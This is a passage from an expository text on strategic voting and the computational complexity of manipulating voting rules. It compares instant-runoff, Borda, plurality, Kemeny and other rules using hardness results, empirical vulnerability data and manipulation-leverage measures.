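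The hardness proofs also assume, in the liars' favour, that the coalition knows every other ballot and that its members follow the plan. *The Complexity of Safe Manipulation under Scoring Rules* points out that the usual models take this coordination for granted. Real voters must guess how others will vote, and the others may be lying too. A wrong guess can leave a liar worse off than if she had voted honestly.

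The first argument against relying on hardness is that NP-completeness concerns only the hardest elections. Betzler and colleagues concluded that the elections their proof produces do not resemble realistic ones. In those elections, nearly all the candidates must be ahead of p, and the allowances must be exactly used up across a large group of rivals but not across most smaller groups. Betzler and colleagues say that their theorem has little bearing on whether people can manipulate real Borda elections.

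Hardness gives small electorates little protection. The members of a five-person hiring committee often know each other's opinions and rarely have many candidates. In the four-candidate example, the two colluders could check by hand all 36 pairs of ballots with p in first place. For instant-runoff voting, the best exact method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of voters times the number of possible rankings. With five candidates and 10,000 voters, that product is about 1.2 million, so a computer finishes in an instant.

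Ordinary software can usually work out how to manipulate even large elections. Davies and colleagues generated random Borda elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters, and looked for the smallest coalition that could elect a given candidate. A general-purpose solver found it within an hour in 32,502 of 32,679 cases.

They also designed quicker methods, which pool the coalition's points instead of building one ballot after another. A coalition of t members has t copies of each score, and each rival must receive t scores. Davies and colleagues proved that any such assignment can be turned into proper ballots. Any j different scores occur jt times in total, and no rival holds more than t of them, so they are spread over at least j rivals. By a classical theorem about matchings, we can therefore take each score once, from a different rival, to form the first ballot. Repeating this gives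 the others.

The best method tested repeatedly picks the rival with the most room per score still due and gives it the largest score that fits. It found the smallest coalition in 99 per cent of the elections that the solver had settled, compared with 75 per cent for the greedy method. It did equally well when the votes resembled each other.

#### Random lies

A further argument against hardness as a barrier is that a liar may not need to search cleverly. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, consider n voters who each pick one of all the rankings of k options at random. They assume that a rule is not almost strategyproof already, in the sense that making it strategyproof would mean changing its outcome on at least a fraction ε of all lists of ballots. The probability that some voter can gain by lying is then at least

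ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

Even shuffling four neighbouring options on a random voter's ballot makes her better off with a probability that has a similar lower limit. These limits shrink only as powers of n and k, whereas the number of possible ballots grows much faster than any power of k. Computational hardness therefore cannot make every profitable lie hard to find.

An earlier theorem in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) covered only rules that treat all options alike. Ordinary rules often do not, because they break ties by a fixed order that favours some options. For example, if two voters disagree about two options, a rule that treats the voters alike has to favour one option.

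The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. For 100 voters, four options and an ε of 0.1, it ensures only that a profitable lie exists with probability at least about 10⁻²⁸⁸. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to improve them. Real voters also do not choose rankings at random. To learn how often profitable lies exist, we need data from actual ballots.

### How often a coalition could gain

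Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, counted the elections in which a group of voters of any size could have changed the winner to a candidate they all preferred. He used two collections of ballots, each covering 3 to 11 candidates.

- The first contains 11,215 elections that he derived from 2,243 sets of Netflix ratings, with 1,000 to 91,880 voters each.
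- The second contains 10,044 elections that he derived from 162 political elections recorded by the organisation FairVote, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. Many of these voters ranked only some candidates, and he completed their ballots at random.

Under instant-runoff voting, a coalition could have gained in fewer than 12 per cent of the Netflix elections, whatever the number of candidates. The other rules were more vulnerable. Under the *veto rule*, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, a coalition could have gained in nearly every election with five or more candidates. The political elections were much less open to manipulation overall, but the order of the rules by vulnerability was almost the same.

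Durand explains this order with a one-parameter model, in which a certain share of the voters have the same ranking and the rest pick rankings at random. Each rule has a threshold for this share. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost certainly gain if the share is below the threshold and almost certainly cannot if it is above, so a rule with a lower threshold is more resistant.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Threshold with 5 candidates | With 10 |
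|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with runoff | Majority vote between the two candidates with the most first places | 9% | 15% |
| Schulze | Strongest chains of comparisons | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny | Top of the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | Most first places | 23% | 29% |
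| Copeland | Most victories in one-to-one comparisons | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | Most points | 50% | 73% |
| Veto | Fewest last places | 100% | 100% |

Under plurality with five candidates, the favourite gets the first places of all voters who share the common ranking and a fifth of the remaining votes. Half of the remaining voters prefer a given rival to the favourite. If they all vote for that rival, the rival wins when half of the remaining votes exceed a fifth of them plus the common share. This happens when the common share is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent, which is the threshold for plurality.

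The model closely predicted the order of the rules in both collections. It misplaced a few, mainly two that are not in the table. For elections with few candidates, it overestimated how vulnerable the veto rule was compared with other rules. Rules with the same threshold behaved alike. Schulze's rule and three others, all with a threshold of one seventh, differed by less than half a percentage point in how often a coalition could gain.

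These measurements show that a rule can make profitable lies hard to find without making them rare, a distinction missing from the argument for hardness. Finding a profitable lie is easy under Schulze's rule and NP-hard under the Borda rule, yet coalitions have far more opportunities to gain under the Borda rule. For all but a few per cent of the elections, Durand's software also determined whether a coalition could gain, even under rules for which computing the winner is NP-hard.

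#### Why instant-runoff voting resists

Under instant-runoff voting, finding a successful manipulation is computationally hard, and opportunities to manipulate are rare for a reason unrelated to computation. Call c a *super Condorcet winner* if, in every group of k ≥ 2 candidates that includes c, more than 1/k of the voters like c best. In a group of three, for example, c must be the favourite of more than a third of the voters.

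Suppose c has more than the average number of first-place votes in every set of remaining candidates that includes c. Then instant-runoff voting elects c, and no coalition can gain by misreporting its rankings. If the members of a coalition all prefer d to c, none of them honestly ranks c first while both remain. All of c's honest votes therefore come from outside the coalition, and c keeps them. These votes exceed the average, so c is never last while d remains, and d cannot win.

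De Panafieu and colleagues studied large electorates in which every ranking is equally likely, which is close to a worst case for manipulation. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can gain by misreporting its rankings tends to 1 under plurality and the Borda rule, and also under plurality with runoff when there are at least four candidates. Under instant-runoff voting, the limit is below 1 for any number of candidates.

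All these figures allow coalitions of thousands of people, and small coalitions have much less power. De Panafieu and colleagues cite a result by Lirong Xia that, when rankings are random, the probability that a coalition of at most B people can gain is roughly proportional to B divided by the square root of the number of voters. Quadrupling the number of voters thus roughly halves the chance that a coalition of at most ten people can gain. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore read the figures for large coalitions as a measure of regret, meaning how often a large group of honest voters would discover after the count that they could have had a winner they all preferred.

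### What a lie is worth in extra votes

How often voters can gain by lying is a separate question from how powerful their lies are. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures that power in extra honest votes. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to guarantee her a result at least as good as her best lie would get.

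| Rule | Manipulation leverage with m candidates and n voters | With 4 candidates and 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Instant-runoff | n − 1 | 1,000 |

Under the Borda rule, suppose Ada's best lie elects x, and let y be any candidate she likes less than x. One lying ballot can put x at most m − 1 points ahead of y. Each honest ballot puts x at least one point ahead of y, so her honest ballot and m − 2 copies of it put x at least as far ahead as the lie does. Then y cannot win, so the winner is either x or a candidate she likes more.

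Under plurality, suppose half of the other voters support a and half support b. Ada likes c best and b second. She can elect b by falsely ranking b first, whereas copies of her honest ballot only help c, who has no other supporters. The copies get her a better result than a only when she and they outnumber the supporters of a. Under instant-runoff voting, she may need so many copies that they form a majority.

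The Borda rule does badly on Durand's measure because a coalition very often has an opportunity to gain. It does well on Berker and colleagues' measure because no single voter's lie has the effect of more than m − 2 extra votes, however large the electorate. Instant-runoff voting offers few opportunities, but in the worst case one lie can have as much effect as a majority. The two measures differ partly because Durand counts coalitions of any size, while Berker and colleagues consider one voter in the election where lying helps her most.

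A voter can also bring in extra votes instead of searching for a lie. With four candidates, if she votes honestly and drives two neighbours with the same preferences to the polls, she does at least as well as she could by lying. She needs no computation and no knowledge of the other ballots. If lying takes more effort than the drive, the difficulty of computing a lie no longer matters to her.

Berker and colleagues proved that if a rule treats voters alike and lets every candidate win for some ballots, its leverage cannot stay below m − 2 for all sizes of electorate. So no such rule has lower leverage than the Borda rule at every size. Plurality can have lower leverage in small electorates. With seven voters and ten candidates, its leverage is 3, while the Borda rule's is 8.

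### Returning a whole ranking

A hiring committee may need a ranking of the applicants instead of a single winner. The total objective then gives the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counted over all voters and all pairs of options. If voters also judge a ranking by how many pairs it orders differently from their own, the rule is strategyproof for up to three options, given suitable tie-breaking, but not for four or more.

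Lederer's impossibility theorem shows that changing the rule does not help unless the group gives up equal treatment of voters or respect for unanimous comparisons. The theorem covers five or more options when the number of voters is even, and four options when it is a multiple of four. A SAT solver proved two small cases, five options with two voters and four options with four voters, and induction extends them to larger ones. The written proof of one of these cases takes more than 20 pages, so Lederer and Manuel Eberl also verified the whole theorem with the proof checker Isabelle.

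The majority's choices between pairs of options sometimes form a ranking. In a separate result, Lederer proved by hand that, with four or more options and enough voters, no strategyproof rule always returns that ranking when it exists.

The Kemeny rule meets a weaker requirement, that a voter can never lie to get another ranking that lies between her own and the result of voting honestly. A ranking lies between two others if it agrees with both wherever they agree with each other. Any profitable lie must therefore also reverse some pairs that the honest result ordered as she does.

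A voter can gain a lot by lying. Lederer measures this by the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a voter can increase her satisfaction by lying. Her satisfaction is the number of pairs of options on which she agrees with the result. With five options there are ten pairs, and the ratio for the Kemeny rule is between 5 and 10. The ratio has no limit for rules that order the options by points, such as the Borda rule, because a voter who would agree with the result on no pairs if she voted honestly can sometimes gain by lying.

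The best rule Lederer found ranks options by the worst position any voter gives them, so an option everybody places in the top three comes before one somebody places last. Its ratio is m − 2 for m options, or 3 for five options. No other rule that respects unanimous comparisons and scores each option by how often it appears in each position has a better ratio.
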